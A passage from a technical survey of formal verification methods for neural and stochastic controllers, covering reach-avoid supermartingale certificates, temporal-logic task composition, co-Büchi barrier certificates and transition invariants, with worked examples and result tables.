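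If the condition fails at a grid point even without the margin τK, V is not a valid certificate, and the point goes back to the learner as a counterexample. If it fails only because of the margin, a finer grid near that point may reduce the margin enough for the condition to hold. Badings and colleagues refine the grid locally and choose the new spacing based on how badly the condition failed.

The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Distance here is the sum of the differences in all coordinates, so with d variables each coordinate may differ from the grid point by only τ/d. The cells become narrower as well as more numerous. For a region three units wide in every direction and τ = 0.01, a uniform grid needs:

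| State variables | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150 |
| 2 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 91 million |
| 4 | 130 billion |

Local refinement avoids many of these cells, but their number still grows in the same basic way. The check is still in use. *VeRecycle* (2025), a paper on keeping part of a guarantee after the system changes, describes the same combination of cells, Lipschitz constants and interval bounds.

### The first experiments

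Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three systems with two state variables each. The controllers and certificates had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and each attempt had a three-hour limit. For comparison, they trained ranking supermartingales without regard to the unsafe set, then calculated the reach-avoid probability these proved.

| System | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Ranking supermartingale |
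|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited commands | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | Failed |

Training for arrival and safety together clearly helped, but two of the tasks are easier than they sound. In the linear system, every run starts within 0.05 of the target, the unsafe set is more than a unit away, and the noise moves the state by at most 0.01 per step, so the true success probability is probably much closer to 1 than 93.3% is. In the pendulum task, both state variables start within 0.1 of the target's range. Collision avoidance is the only task in which the system starts far from its goal, and there is an obstacle on either side of that goal.

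A second experiment started from controllers with much less training. With the controller fixed, the method failed on all three systems. When it could adjust the controller, it certified probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The linear system's 96.7% is higher than the result from its better-trained controller, so these figures partly reflect how well the search for a certificate went.

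The theory allows for a fixed controller, but the controllers certified here were all adjusted during the search, which matters to anyone who has to verify an existing controller.

### Logarithmic certificates

A high p forces V to be steep. V must rise from at most 1 on the starting set to at least 1/(1 - p) on the unsafe set, so, as Badings and colleagues point out, its Lipschitz constant is at least

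(1/(1 - p) - 1)/(distance between the two sets)

In the running example the distance is 1, so p = 0.99 requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 99. The steep function in the table above has this slope, and checking it takes about 19,000 grid points instead of 400. For p = 0.999999, the same construction needs almost 200 million grid points, even though the state is a single number.

Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. If V now stands for that logarithm, the conditions are:

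1. V ≤ 0 on the starting set.
2. V ≥ log(1/(1 - p)) on the unsafe set.
3. log E[exp(V at the next state)] ≤ V - ε outside the target, wherever V < log(1/(1 - p)).

The function exp(V) is then an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale. For p = 0.999999, V has to rise by 13.8 between the two sets, compared with 999,999 for an ordinary certificate.

The logarithm also makes the grid check less strict. Between a grid point and a nearby state, V at the next state changes by at most τK, so exp(V) changes by at most a factor of exp(τK). The safety margin is therefore a percentage of the certificate's value, not a fixed amount set by its steepest part. In one of the paper's examples, p is 0.9999 and exp(V) is 148.4 at some grid point. With the old margin, the expected next value would have to be below -51.6, which is impossible because exp(V) is never negative. With the new margin, it only has to be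 below 145.5. The old margin would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension to give the same limit.

Their second improvement is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constants of the networks. The usual bound multiplies the largest possible amplification of each layer, which assumes that a signal can be amplified the most at every layer. They weight each neuron by how much it can affect the output, and also use the fact that ReLU is the average of x and |x|. In a small worked example, the usual bound is 10, each idea alone gives 6, and both together give 4, which is the exact value. These ideas do not always help. For the two-neuron controller of the running example, all these bounds give 1.4, twice the true value, because they do not rule out both neurons being active at once.

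The table compares the full method with a baseline that uses neither improvement. The controllers and certificates had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Each entry gives the highest probability proved and the average time. A setting counts as solved if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes.

| System | State variables | Baseline | Both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9%, 699 s | 99.9999%, 42 s |
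| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | None | 99.9999%, 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 80%, 721 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80%, 252 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | None at 90% or above | 99.9999%, 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | None | 99.99%, 400 s |

On some systems, the new method takes almost no extra time to prove a higher probability p. On the basic linear system, proving 80% took 47 seconds and proving 99.9999% took 42. The main obstacle is still the number of state variables. On a system with four, the method proved probabilities up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

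The learner again adjusts the controller along with the certificate. Badings and colleagues tried initial controllers from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, and most of them led to a proof of reach-avoid with 99.9999% probability. Controllers with more training tended to take slightly longer to verify. No single choice of training settings worked for all systems, and several of the pendulum controllers failed with one choice.

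### Noise in continuous time

The certificates so far cover only the sampling instants. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, deal with systems in which both the motion and the noise are continuous. They describe such a system by a stochastic differential equation, which in one dimension is

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW

The first term is the ordinary motion under the controller. In the second, W is a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous random motion, and g sets the strength of the noise. The expected rate of change of V is

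GV = f(x)V'(x) + ½g(x)²V''(x)

where V' and V'' are the first and second derivatives of V. The second term appears because random movement raises the average of a function that curves upwards. The 0.03 in the running example has the same origin: half the second derivative of x²/4 is 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03.

A reach-avoid certificate V must be at most α on the starting set and at least β on the unsafe set. Outside the target, wherever V ≤ β, its expected rate of change GV must be below some fixed negative number. The success probability is then at least 1 - α/β. The verifier uses interval bounds on cells, as before, but must also bound the network's second derivatives. Those bounds are much looser, so it often has to split cells further.

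Neustroev and colleagues proved a reach-avoid probability of 90% for two systems, each with two state variables. One was a pendulum that a neural controller had to swing from near the bottom to within 90 degrees of upright. Each verification attempt took 15 seconds on average on a laptop, and a certificate needed about three attempts. The other was a random process from financial mathematics with a simple linear controller, and its certificate needed about 11 attempts of 21 seconds each. These times exclude training between attempts.

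They also claim that the system stays in the target with probability at least 90% after it arrives, but their conditions do not prove this. The conditions allow V to rise within its innermost level set, so a run can repeatedly drift to the edge of that set, each time with another chance of escaping. The bound covers only one of these chances, but on the pendulum they keep recurring because the noise never fades.

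Like continuous-time barrier functions, the method also ignores the hold between samples in a digital controller.

### Choosing among the conditions

Several other sets of conditions prove the same kind of result. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them.

The most direct method uses two functions, a stochastic barrier function for safety and a ranking supermartingale for arrival. In the running example, this pair can certify a probability of exactly 1. If the ranking function is bounded, the pair also proves that runs that stay safe return to the target infinitely often. But the barrier function must cover all future time, including after arrival. Under Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, a run will eventually leave any bounded safe region. The barrier can then certify only a probability of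 zero, even if nearly every run reaches the target first.

Reach-avoid supermartingales do not have this problem because their conditions apply only until a run reaches the target. Besides the version above, there is a multiplicative one that requires V to fall by a fixed proportion, as in the deadline calculation. Both define V only on a region, so they need one that no run can leave. In the running example, [-4, 4] is such a region because the next state has absolute value at most 2.6. For the many systems without such a region, one can extend V beyond the region where it was defined and require it to be at least 1/(1 - p) outside that region.

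Another condition uses a bounded function h that acts as a cautious estimate of the success probability. It must be at least p on the starting set, at most 0 on the unsafe set and at most 1 on the target. Everywhere else it must satisfy

h(x) ≤ λ E[h(next state)]

for some λ slightly below 1. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that h at the start is at most the probability of success. A run that reaches the target contributes at most 1, and a run that becomes unsafe contributes at most 0. A run that does neither contributes nothing in the limit, because the powers of λ shrink to zero. Without λ, a loop that stands still outside the target could pass with h = 1. In the running example, h(x) = 1 - x²/9 with λ = 0.984 gives 5/9 again.

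The fifth condition drops λ and adds a second bounded function, whose expected value must rise by at least h(x) at each step. Since a bounded function cannot rise forever, the loop cannot stay indefinitely where h is positive. Neither of these last two conditions requires an inescapable region, or requires the loop to remain safe after reaching the target. For a single starting state, both are complete, meaning that suitable functions exist whenever p is strictly below the true probability, though a polynomial or a small network may not be able to represent them.

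Cao and colleagues tried the conditions on four systems with two state variables. For the three with polynomial dynamics, they searched for polynomial certificates by convex optimization, which took between 0.4 and 18 seconds. They also trained neural certificates with two hidden layers of four or eight neurons, and these failed on two of the three. The third is a simple linear system adapted from Žikelić and colleagues, for which the neural results at p = 0.8 were:

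| Condition | Layers of 4 neurons | Layers of 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier and ranking supermartingale | Failed | Failed |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | Failed | 31 s |
| Multiplicative version | Failed | 14 s |
| Estimate h with λ | 22 s | 33 s |
| Estimate h with a second function | 33 s | 65 s |

The fourth system contains a sine, so only neural certificates were possible. The last two conditions proved a probability of 60% in 47 to 183 seconds, while the barrier and ranking supermartingale failed again.

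The two conditions with h look like the safer choice when the noise is unbounded or no inescapable region is known. There is little evidence for neural controllers, though, because none of the four systems had one. If the closed loop is polynomial, it makes sense to try convex optimization before training a network.

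## Building temporal logic tasks from verified pieces

A reach-avoid proof covers one trip to one goal. A drone that must deliver two parcels in a fixed order makes two trips, and the second starts wherever the first ended. The usual way to prove that a controller completes such a task is to translate the task's temporal logic formula into an automaton and prove a separate reach-avoid requirement for each transition on a path to success.

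### One proof per transition

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) starts from a library of trained networks, each meant to steer the system to one region. It covers only co-safe LTL formulas, which don't use "always" and can be satisfied by a finite run. An automaton for such a formula needs only one final state, and a run satisfies the formula as soon as the automaton reaches that state.

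For "visit region 1, then region 2", the automaton stays in state q₀ while the drone is outside both regions. It moves to q₁ when the drone enters region 1, then to the final state when the drone enters region 2.

To prove a transition from q to q', one needs two sets of plant states. "Stay" contains the states whose labels keep the automaton in q, and "go" contains those whose labels move it to q'. If Rₜ is an over-approximation of the reachable set after t steps, the transition is certain to happen at step H if:

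- Rₜ lies inside "stay" for t = 0, …, H - 1
- R_H lies inside "go"

This is an ordinary reach-avoid proof in which every state outside the two sets counts as unsafe. The full method searches for a series of such proofs:

1. Delete transitions that cannot happen, such as those that require the drone to be in two separate regions at once.
2. If several paths lead to the same automaton state, make one copy of the state for each path, because the set of positions on arrival depends on the path.
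3. From the current automaton state, choose a transition and a controller trained for a region that triggers it, and test the two conditions.
4. If they hold, record the controller and H, and use R_H as the starting set for the next transition. If they fail for every suitable controller, go back and try another transition.
5. Stop at the final state. The recorded list is a schedule of which controller to run and for how many steps.

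Suppose the library for the noise-free running example contains the usual network, A, and a second network, B, which has the same weights but subtracts 1 from the output. Under B the loop is x' = 0.5x - 1, so x converges to -2. The task is to visit the target |x| ≤ 0.6 and then a dock between -2.4 and -1.6.

One step of A takes [1, 2] to [0.5, 1], which lies inside neither "stay" nor "go", so the starting set must again be cut at 1.2. The lower piece reaches [0.5, 0.6] after one step, and the upper piece reaches [0.3, 0.5] after two. Three steps of B then bring both pieces into the dock, between -1.72 and -1.67.

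The experiments used a linear model of a drone with six state variables, and networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. In one task, the drone had to visit two regions in any order and avoid two obstacles. The search found a schedule with three steps for each controller. In another task, the drone had to visit either of two regions. One controller was deliberately poor, trained on 100 examples instead of 16,000, and its reachable sets never got inside its region. The search then switched to the other controller, which needed six steps.

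A third task, visiting region 1 before region 2, failed because one reachable set on the way to region 1 lay entirely inside region 2. Over-approximation error cannot explain this failure, because the set contains every run's state at that point, so every run entered region 2 before reaching region 1.

In general, though, a failed search doesn't show that the task is impossible. The search discards a transition that fails from the current set, even if running another controller for a few steps first would have made it work. It also keeps the first controller that passes, although a different one might leave the drone better placed for the next trip.

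Someone with a single network can use the same idea without the search, by computing the reachable sets under that network and running the automaton on their labels.

### When there is only a simulator

In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to systems with bounded disturbances and unknown equations. To compute the next reachable set, they sample many states from the current set, simulate each for one step, take the smallest convex set that contains the resulting states, and pad it on all sides.

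With 600,000 samples and a padding of 0.03, each set contains the true reachable set with probability of at least 0.9996. For a wheeled robot that had to visit two regions and avoid two obstacles, the schedule took 7 + 26 = 33 steps. The probability that all 33 sets are valid is then at least

0.9996³³ ≈ 0.987

This number is better understood as confidence in the proof, although the paper presents it as a lower bound on the probability that the robot completes its task, because the chance of error comes from the verifier's sampling. If the sets are valid, every run succeeds under any disturbances within their limits, so the number does not mean that 1.3% of runs fail.

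Fewer samples require more padding. With 50,000 samples, the padding had to grow to 0.1. The computation took 12 seconds instead of 66, but the sets on the second trip overlapped the obstacles, and the search failed.

The team also ran a 43-step schedule on a real robot. It completed the task from all 11 starting states they tried, although some of its paths went slightly outside the computed sets. When they put oil on one wheel, the robot left the sets and hit an obstacle. The proof covers only disturbances of at most 0.002 per step in each variable, the limit assumed in the simulator.

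### Learning one controller per edge

If noise makes the arrival time uncertain, a fixed schedule may switch controllers too early. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) switch when the system reaches its target region. They write tasks in a language called SpectRL, joining reach-avoid requirements with "then" and "or". Each task becomes a graph without cycles, whose vertices are regions and whose edges are reach-avoid problems. For each edge, they learn a controller together with a reach-avoid supermartingale, which proves a lower bound on that edge's success probability.

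The lower bounds on the probability of success multiply along a path, because each edge's certificate holds from every state in the region where the edge begins, wherever in that region the previous controller left the system. Three edges with bounds of 0.95 each give a bound of 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 for the whole path.

| Edges on the path | Overall bound if each edge has 0.95 | Bound needed per edge for 0.95 overall |
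|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.995 |

The algorithm visits each vertex after all the vertices with edges into it. For each edge into a vertex, it searches for the highest probability it can prove and multiplies that by the best bound for the edge's starting vertex. It keeps the largest product as that vertex's bound. It skips edges from any vertex whose bound is below the required overall probability, since no path through that vertex can meet it.

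Because losses accumulate, Žikelić and colleagues also derived a better bound from the same certificates. The original bound on the probability of failure is 1/λ, where λ is the value that V must reach on the unsafe set. Suppose that V also shrinks on average by a factor γ per step outside the target, and that the system needs at least N steps to reach the unsafe set. The probability of failure is then at most

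γᴺ/λ

In the noisy running example with V(x) = x²/4, λ is 9/4 and γ is 7/12. The system needs at least one step to get from the starting set to the unsafe set, so the probability of failure is at most (7/12)/(9/4) = 7/27. The same certificate now proves a success probability of at least 74%, up from 56%. The failure bound shrinks by a larger factor for systems that move in small steps. With λ = 100, γ = 0.99 and the step size from the paper's experiment, the proven success probability rises from 99% to 99.87%.

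In the experiment, an agent had to cross a square floor plan of nine rooms, from one corner room to the opposite one, without touching a wall, and every step was noisy. A single controller for the whole trip occasionally hit a wall, and the method found no certificate for it. The method did certify nine shorter trips, with a limit of four hours for each, at probabilities from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best path combined three of these trips, and the bound for the whole path was 33.0%. The method could not certify the most obvious route, through the bottom right room, which is a good reason to let the algorithm choose the path.

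A guarantee of 33% is too low for practical use, but the controllers never touched a wall in simulation, so most of the gap between the guarantee and the simulated results probably comes from the certificates. Badings and colleagues later reached 99.9999% with logarithmic certificates, and three edges at that level would give a guarantee of 99.9997%.

### Formulas with deadlines

If every part of a temporal logic formula has a time limit, a verifier can evaluate the formula directly on the reachable sets. Such formulas are usually written in signal temporal logic (STL). As Manganaris and colleagues explain, STL's basic statements compare a function of the state with a threshold, and its temporal operators have time windows, such as "eventually within two seconds". An STL formula also has a robustness value for each run, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates it.

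For the statement |x| ≤ 0.6, the robustness is the margin 0.6 - |x|. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its window and "always" the smallest. In the same way, "or" takes the larger of two values and "and" the smaller. On a reachable set, each margin becomes an interval:

| Step | Reachable set | Margin to target, 0.6 - \|x\| | Margin to unsafe set, 3 - \|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [-1.4, -0.4] | [1, 2] |
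| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [-0.4, 0.1] | [2, 2.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.35] | [2.5, 2.75] |

For "eventually in the target within two steps", the largest lower end is 0.1 and the largest upper end is 0.35, so the robustness lies in [0.1, 0.35]. For "always safe within two steps", it lies in [1, 2]. The robustness of their conjunction lies in [0.1, 0.35]. Every run satisfies the conjunction because the lower end is positive. If the upper end were negative, every run would violate it, and if the interval had zero in its interior, the result would be inconclusive.

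*pacSTL* (2025) does this calculation on reachable sets estimated from data. Both the sets and the final robustness interval come with statistical guarantees. The paper uses the method to verify a quadrotor flight and to monitor an encounter between ships as it happens.

Treating each step's margin separately loses information about how the steps are related. In the running example, the state at step 1 is always exactly twice the state at step 2, but the intervals do not include this relation, so the method still needs a common arrival time to prove "eventually". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) instead turns the formula itself into a ReLU network, using the fact that the larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b - a) and the smaller is a - ReLU(a - b). When attached to the loop, this network outputs the robustness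 of a run, so the verifier only has to bound one number as a function of the starting state.

A tool can also compute how likely a formula is to hold. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) uses star sets whose factors follow a normal distribution. The probability of a set is the probability that its factors meet the set's linear constraints. Suppose the running example starts at 1.5 + 0.25a, where a is a standard normal variable restricted to [-2, 2]. The state is in the target after one step if a ≤ -1.2, which has a probability of about 10%, and it is certain to be there after two steps. Only the starting state is random here, whereas supermartingales handle new noise at every step.

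Branching-time logics add the phrases "on every continuation" and "on some continuation". With a time limit, these correspond to the must and may sets of backward reachability, respectively. In the noisy running example, some but not all continuations from x = 2 are in the target after one step.

### Placing barriers between transitions

The methods so far prove that good things happen. An alternative is to describe the bad runs with a Büchi automaton and prove that the loop has none. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, describe the standard way of doing this, which they trace to Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski:

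1. List the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state and then on to an accepting state again.
2. On each path, pick two consecutive transitions, one that reads label a and one that reads label b.
3. Find a barrier function that is at most zero on every state labelled a, positive on every state labelled b, and never rises along a run. The loop then cannot get from an a-state to a b-state, which cuts the path.
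4. If every path has a cut, the loop has no bad run.

Each cut is an ordinary safety problem over unlimited time, so existing barrier tools can solve it. But the barrier has to separate all states with label a from all states with label b, including states the closed loop never visits, and it doesn't take into account the run's earlier path.

The noise-free running example shows how this can fail. The requirement is "eventually always target", so a bad run is outside the target infinitely often. From x = 2, the loop is outside the target only at steps 0 and 1, so the requirement holds.

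The barrier |x| - 0.6 rules out a path that goes from inside the target to outside. But the automaton also has a path labeled "outside" at every step. Any two consecutive transitions on that path have the same label, so a barrier would have to be both at most zero and positive on the same states, which is impossible. Unrolling the cycle further doesn't help, because it only adds more pairs with the same label.

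### Counting the visits

Murali and colleagues repair this by counting. They fix a number k and prove that the run visits a given region at most k times. This is a safety property of the loop with a counter added, since the counter must never go past k. Their co-Büchi barrier certificate is a function B(x, i), where i counts the earlier visits, from 0 to k. For a noise-free loop x' = g(x), it must satisfy four conditions:

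1. B(x, 0) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x, k) > 0 for every state in the region.
3. B(g(x), i) ≤ B(x, i) for every state outside the region.
4. B(g(x), i + 1) ≤ B(x, i) for every state in the region, if i < k.

B starts at or below zero and never increases, even when the counter goes up. Visit k + 1 would put the state in the region with the counter at k, where B is positive, so that visit cannot happen. When k = 0, the conditions are those of an ordinary barrier that never increases.

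For the running example, the region is everything outside the target, k is 2, and a suitable certificate is

B(x, i) = 2ⁱ|x| - 2.4

B is at most -0.4 on the starting set. With i = 2, it equals 4|x| - 2.4, which is positive exactly where |x| > 0.6. Outside the target, the state halves while the factor 2ⁱ doubles, so B stays the same. Inside the target, only the state changes, so B falls or stays at -2.4.

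| Step | x | Earlier visits, i | B(x, i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | -0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | -0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | -0.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2 | -1.4 |

The value of k is not known in advance, so the search starts at 0 and raises k until it finds a certificate or reaches a limit. For a general formula, B also depends on the state of the automaton for bad runs, and the region consists of the automaton's accepting states. The automaton may be nondeterministic, because the conditions must hold for every move it could make. Whenever barriers between transitions succeed, a co-Büchi certificate of no higher degree also exists.

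The same certificate can prove recurrence, written "always eventually target". The automaton for bad runs guesses a moment after which the run stays outside the target forever. Bounding its accepting visits by k means the run never stays outside the target for more than k steps.

Murali and colleagues found polynomial certificates for three systems:

| System | State variables | k | Degree | Time |
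|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling room | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 hours |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 3 | 6 | About 5 minutes |
| Kuramoto oscillators | 3 | 2 | 4 | About 20 minutes |

They used an SMT solver for the room and sum-of-squares programming for the other two, which probably explains why the simplest system took the longest. For the Kuramoto oscillators, they replaced each sine with a cubic polynomial, so the proof covers the approximation. None of the systems has a neural controller. If one did, the verifier would have to check the conditions for every combination of counter value and automaton state.

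### When no bound exists

Every run can make finitely many visits even if no single limit holds for all runs. Suppose the noise-free running example could start at any real number. Every run would still settle in the target, but a run from 0.6 × 2ⁿ would first spend n steps outside it. For any k, some run would make more than k visits, so no co-Büchi certificate exists although the requirement is true. Murali and colleagues state that a certificate exists whenever a system visits the region only finitely often, but their proof uses the largest number of visits over all starts, which does not exist here. Closure certificates are an alternative that relates pairs of states instead of counting visits.

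Noise can remove the bound even when the starting set is small. Let the disturbance in the running example be uniform on [-0.3, 0.3]. Once the state is in the target, it stays there, because the next state is at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 in size. From anywhere in [1, 2], the loop enters the target with probability one, so "eventually always target" holds with probability one. But a run that starts at 2 can stay outside the target for any given number of steps if the disturbance stays close enough to 0.3. Each such delay has a positive probability, so for every k the probability of at most k visits outside the target is below one.

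## Why these proofs do not extend to every temporal requirement

Reach-avoid proofs have a more basic limitation than proofs that count visits, because they cover a run only until it arrives.

### What a reach-avoid proof leaves open

In the noisy running example, V(x) = x²/4 certifies reach-avoid with probability at least 5/9, regardless of how the loop behaves from states inside the target. The table compares three versions of the loop that behave identically until they first reach the target.

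| Next state from inside the target | Certified reach-avoid probability | Probability of visiting the target infinitely often | Probability of eventually staying in it forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x + w, as before | 5/9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 5/9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5, where the state then remains | 5/9 | 0 | 0 |

The certificate allows the third version because V(3.5) is about 3.06, and it sets no condition on the next step from states where V is above 9/4. The same certificate fits all three loops, so it cannot prove recurrence or persistence, since only some of the loops meet each of those requirements.

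In the long run, the original loop spends about 14% of its steps outside the target. From a state x in [-2, 2], the next state is outside the target with probability |x|/2.4. The long-run average of x² is 0.16, because 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.16. For |x| up to 1.2, the expected absolute value of the next state is 0.3 + x²/4.8, so |x| averages 0.3 + 0.16/4.8 = 1/3. The fraction of steps outside the target is therefore (1/3)/2.4 = 5/36. The loop never settles inside for good, because its chance of leaving within any two steps is always at least 1/48.

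### When arrival does imply recurrence

A proof that the loop reaches the target also proves recurrence if it holds from every state in a set that the loop never leaves. In the noisy example, [-2, 2] is such a set. From any state in it outside the target, V falls by at least 0.0375 per step on average, so the loop reaches the target with probability one. If the loop later leaves the target, it is still in [-2, 2], so the same proof shows that it returns with probability one. The loop therefore visits the target infinitely often with probability one.

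The certificate also bounds the average return time. A step that starts in the target ends at a state of size at most 0.9, where V is at most 0.2025. After each departure, the loop therefore needs at most 0.2025/0.0375 = 5.4 more steps on average to return.

A run can reach the target infinitely often even if each attempt might fail. Abate and Ichtchenko build on Orey's theorem, a classical result. Suppose that from every state in a set A, the chance of later reaching a set B is at least some fixed positive number. Then, with probability one, a run that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. In the noisy example, A can be [-2, 2] and B the target, since the chance of being in the target at the next step is always at least 1/6.

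This works only if the system can try again after a failed attempt. If failure means a crash, the risks accumulate. If each leg of a robot's patrol route has a certified success probability of 0.99, the guaranteed probability of completing 100 legs is about 37%, and for 1,000 legs it is about 0.004%. For an endless patrol the guarantee is zero, so the safety part of the requirement needs a separate proof that covers all future time.

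A proof made only for given initial states usually cannot be repeated in this way. In the noise-free example, the reachable sets from [1, 2] prove that the state reaches the target by step 2. But the state is then in [0.25, 0.5], outside [1, 2], so the proof does not apply to the rest of the run. If we change the loop so that any state with absolute value below 0.25 jumps to 2.5 and stays there, the first two steps from [1, 2] are unchanged and the proof is still correct. However, every run now leaves the target and never returns.

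A larger starting set can solve this. From [-2, 2], the original noise-free loop reaches [-1, 1] and then [-0.5, 0.5], which lies inside both the target and the starting set. The same two-step proof applies from there, so the loop is in the target at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on.

Sometimes no suitable inescapable set exists. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and adds a random number between -2 and 1 at each step. If the walk exceeds 100, it stops moving. The requirement is to be at or below zero infinitely often. The walk drifts down by 0.5 per step on average, so it nearly always meets the requirement, but it has a tiny chance of climbing past 100. Any set that contains the starting states and that the walk never leaves must therefore include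 states above 100, from which the walk never returns to zero.

The argument still works inside the region x ≤ 100. With probability one, a walk from any state there either reaches x ≤ 0 or leaves the region, so the requirement holds with at least the probability that the walk never leaves. Below 100, e^(1.54x) falls slightly on average at each step, so it is a supermartingale. The chance of ever passing 100 is therefore at most e^(1.54 × (3 - 100)), which is less than 10⁻⁶⁴.

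### Requirements that hold only as a whole

Many requirements are conditional, such as "if the battery runs low infinitely often, the robot visits the charger infinitely often". Let A be the set of states where the battery is low and B the set of states where the robot is at the charger. The requirement is the Streett pair (A, B), meaning that the robot visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often.

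Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the start. If the coin lands heads, the robot patrols forever, and in each round its battery runs low and it goes to the charger. If the coin lands tails, the robot stays parked with a full battery and never visits either set.

| Coin | A finitely often | B infinitely often | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | False | True | True |
| Tails | True | False | True |
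| Probability of being true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The requirement holds with probability 1, but each half holds with probability only 1/2. A sound method therefore cannot prove either that A stops with probability 1 or that B recurs with probability 1. Proving that each half holds with probability 1/2 is not enough, because the same probabilities would arise if both halves were true on heads and false on tails, and the requirement would then hold with probability only 1/2.

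Abate and colleagues make the same point with a process that starts at zero and, depending on a coin toss, counts either up through the positive integers or down through the odd negative ones. With probability one, its value is even infinitely often or negative from some point on. Earlier supermartingale rules could not prove this because they treated recurrence and persistence separately.

In the robot example, one could consider heads and tails separately, and prove recurrence for one and persistence for the other. Abate and Ichtchenko show that a version of this idea always works. For each pair (A, B), it uses an additional set J of states outside A, from which the chance of ever returning to A is at most some fixed number below one. If the requirement holds with probability one, the proof has two parts:

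1. From every state of a set that the loop never leaves, the loop reaches B or J at some later step with probability one. It therefore keeps visiting at least one of them forever.
2. If it keeps visiting J, then A must stop, because every visit to J has at least a fixed chance of being followed by no more visits to A.

For the robot, J is the set of parked states, from which the chance of returning to A is zero. In general that chance can be positive, as another of their examples shows. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. While the gambler is in debt, the coin is biased, and we take the chance of winning to be 1/4. From a debt of one dollar, the chance of ever getting back to zero is then 1/3, so the chance of getting out of debt n times is at most (1/3)ⁿ. With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt and never gets out.

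A reach-avoid-remain certificate cannot prove this. It would need a set of debts that the gambler can never leave, but the gambler can recover from any debt, however large. A ranking supermartingale cannot even prove that the gambler ever falls into debt. This happens with probability one, but the expected number of tosses is infinite, and a ranking supermartingale implies a finite expected time.

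Arrival and safety proofs can therefore be combined to prove any omega-regular requirement, if someone finds the right regions. But J may be hard to find, because its definition involves the probability of an event at any future time, which cannot be checked by looking at one step.

### Ruling out endless repetition

To prove that a run visits a region only finitely often, we can look for a quantity that decreases from each visit to the next. Any number of steps may pass between two visits, so conditions on single steps can be misleading. For example, the loop x' = -x, started at 1, alternates forever between steps from positive to negative and steps from negative to positive, even though neither kind of step can repeat forever on its own, since neither can occur twice in a row.

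*Transition Invariants* (Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2004) solves this for program termination by considering pairs of states any number of steps apart. A transition invariant is a relation that contains every pair (x, y) for which a run can visit x and later visit y. A relation is well-founded if there is no infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … whose consecutive pairs all belong to it. Podelski and Rybalchenko prove that a program terminates if and only if it has a transition invariant that is the union of finitely many well-founded relations.

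In the example x' = -x, a state that starts at 1 returns to 1 after two steps. The pair (1, 1) belongs to neither of the two kinds of step, so their union is not a transition invariant and the false proof fails.

Their proof uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose a run is infinite. For any two times i < j, the pair (xᵢ, xⱼ) belongs to at least one of the relations, and we can label the two times with one such relation. By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite set of times in which every two have the same label. The states at those times form an infinite chain in a single relation, which is impossible because the relation is well-founded. The times may be arbitrarily far apart, so the relations must cover all pairs, not only consecutive states.

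Using several relations can also avoid the need for a complicated ranking function. Consider a drone with some parcels to deliver. At each step it either uses up one of its remaining attempts for the current parcel or moves on to the next parcel, for which it gets any finite number of attempts. It always finishes, but from a state with two parcels left there is no limit on the number of steps this could take. A real-valued ranking function that falls by a fixed amount per step would imply such a limit, so none exists. Two simple relations are enough:

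- The number of parcels has fallen.
- The number of parcels is the same and the number of attempts has fallen.

Between any two times, the drone has either moved on to another parcel at least once, so the first relation holds, or only used up attempts, so the second holds. Both relations are well-founded because a non-negative whole number cannot keep decreasing forever.

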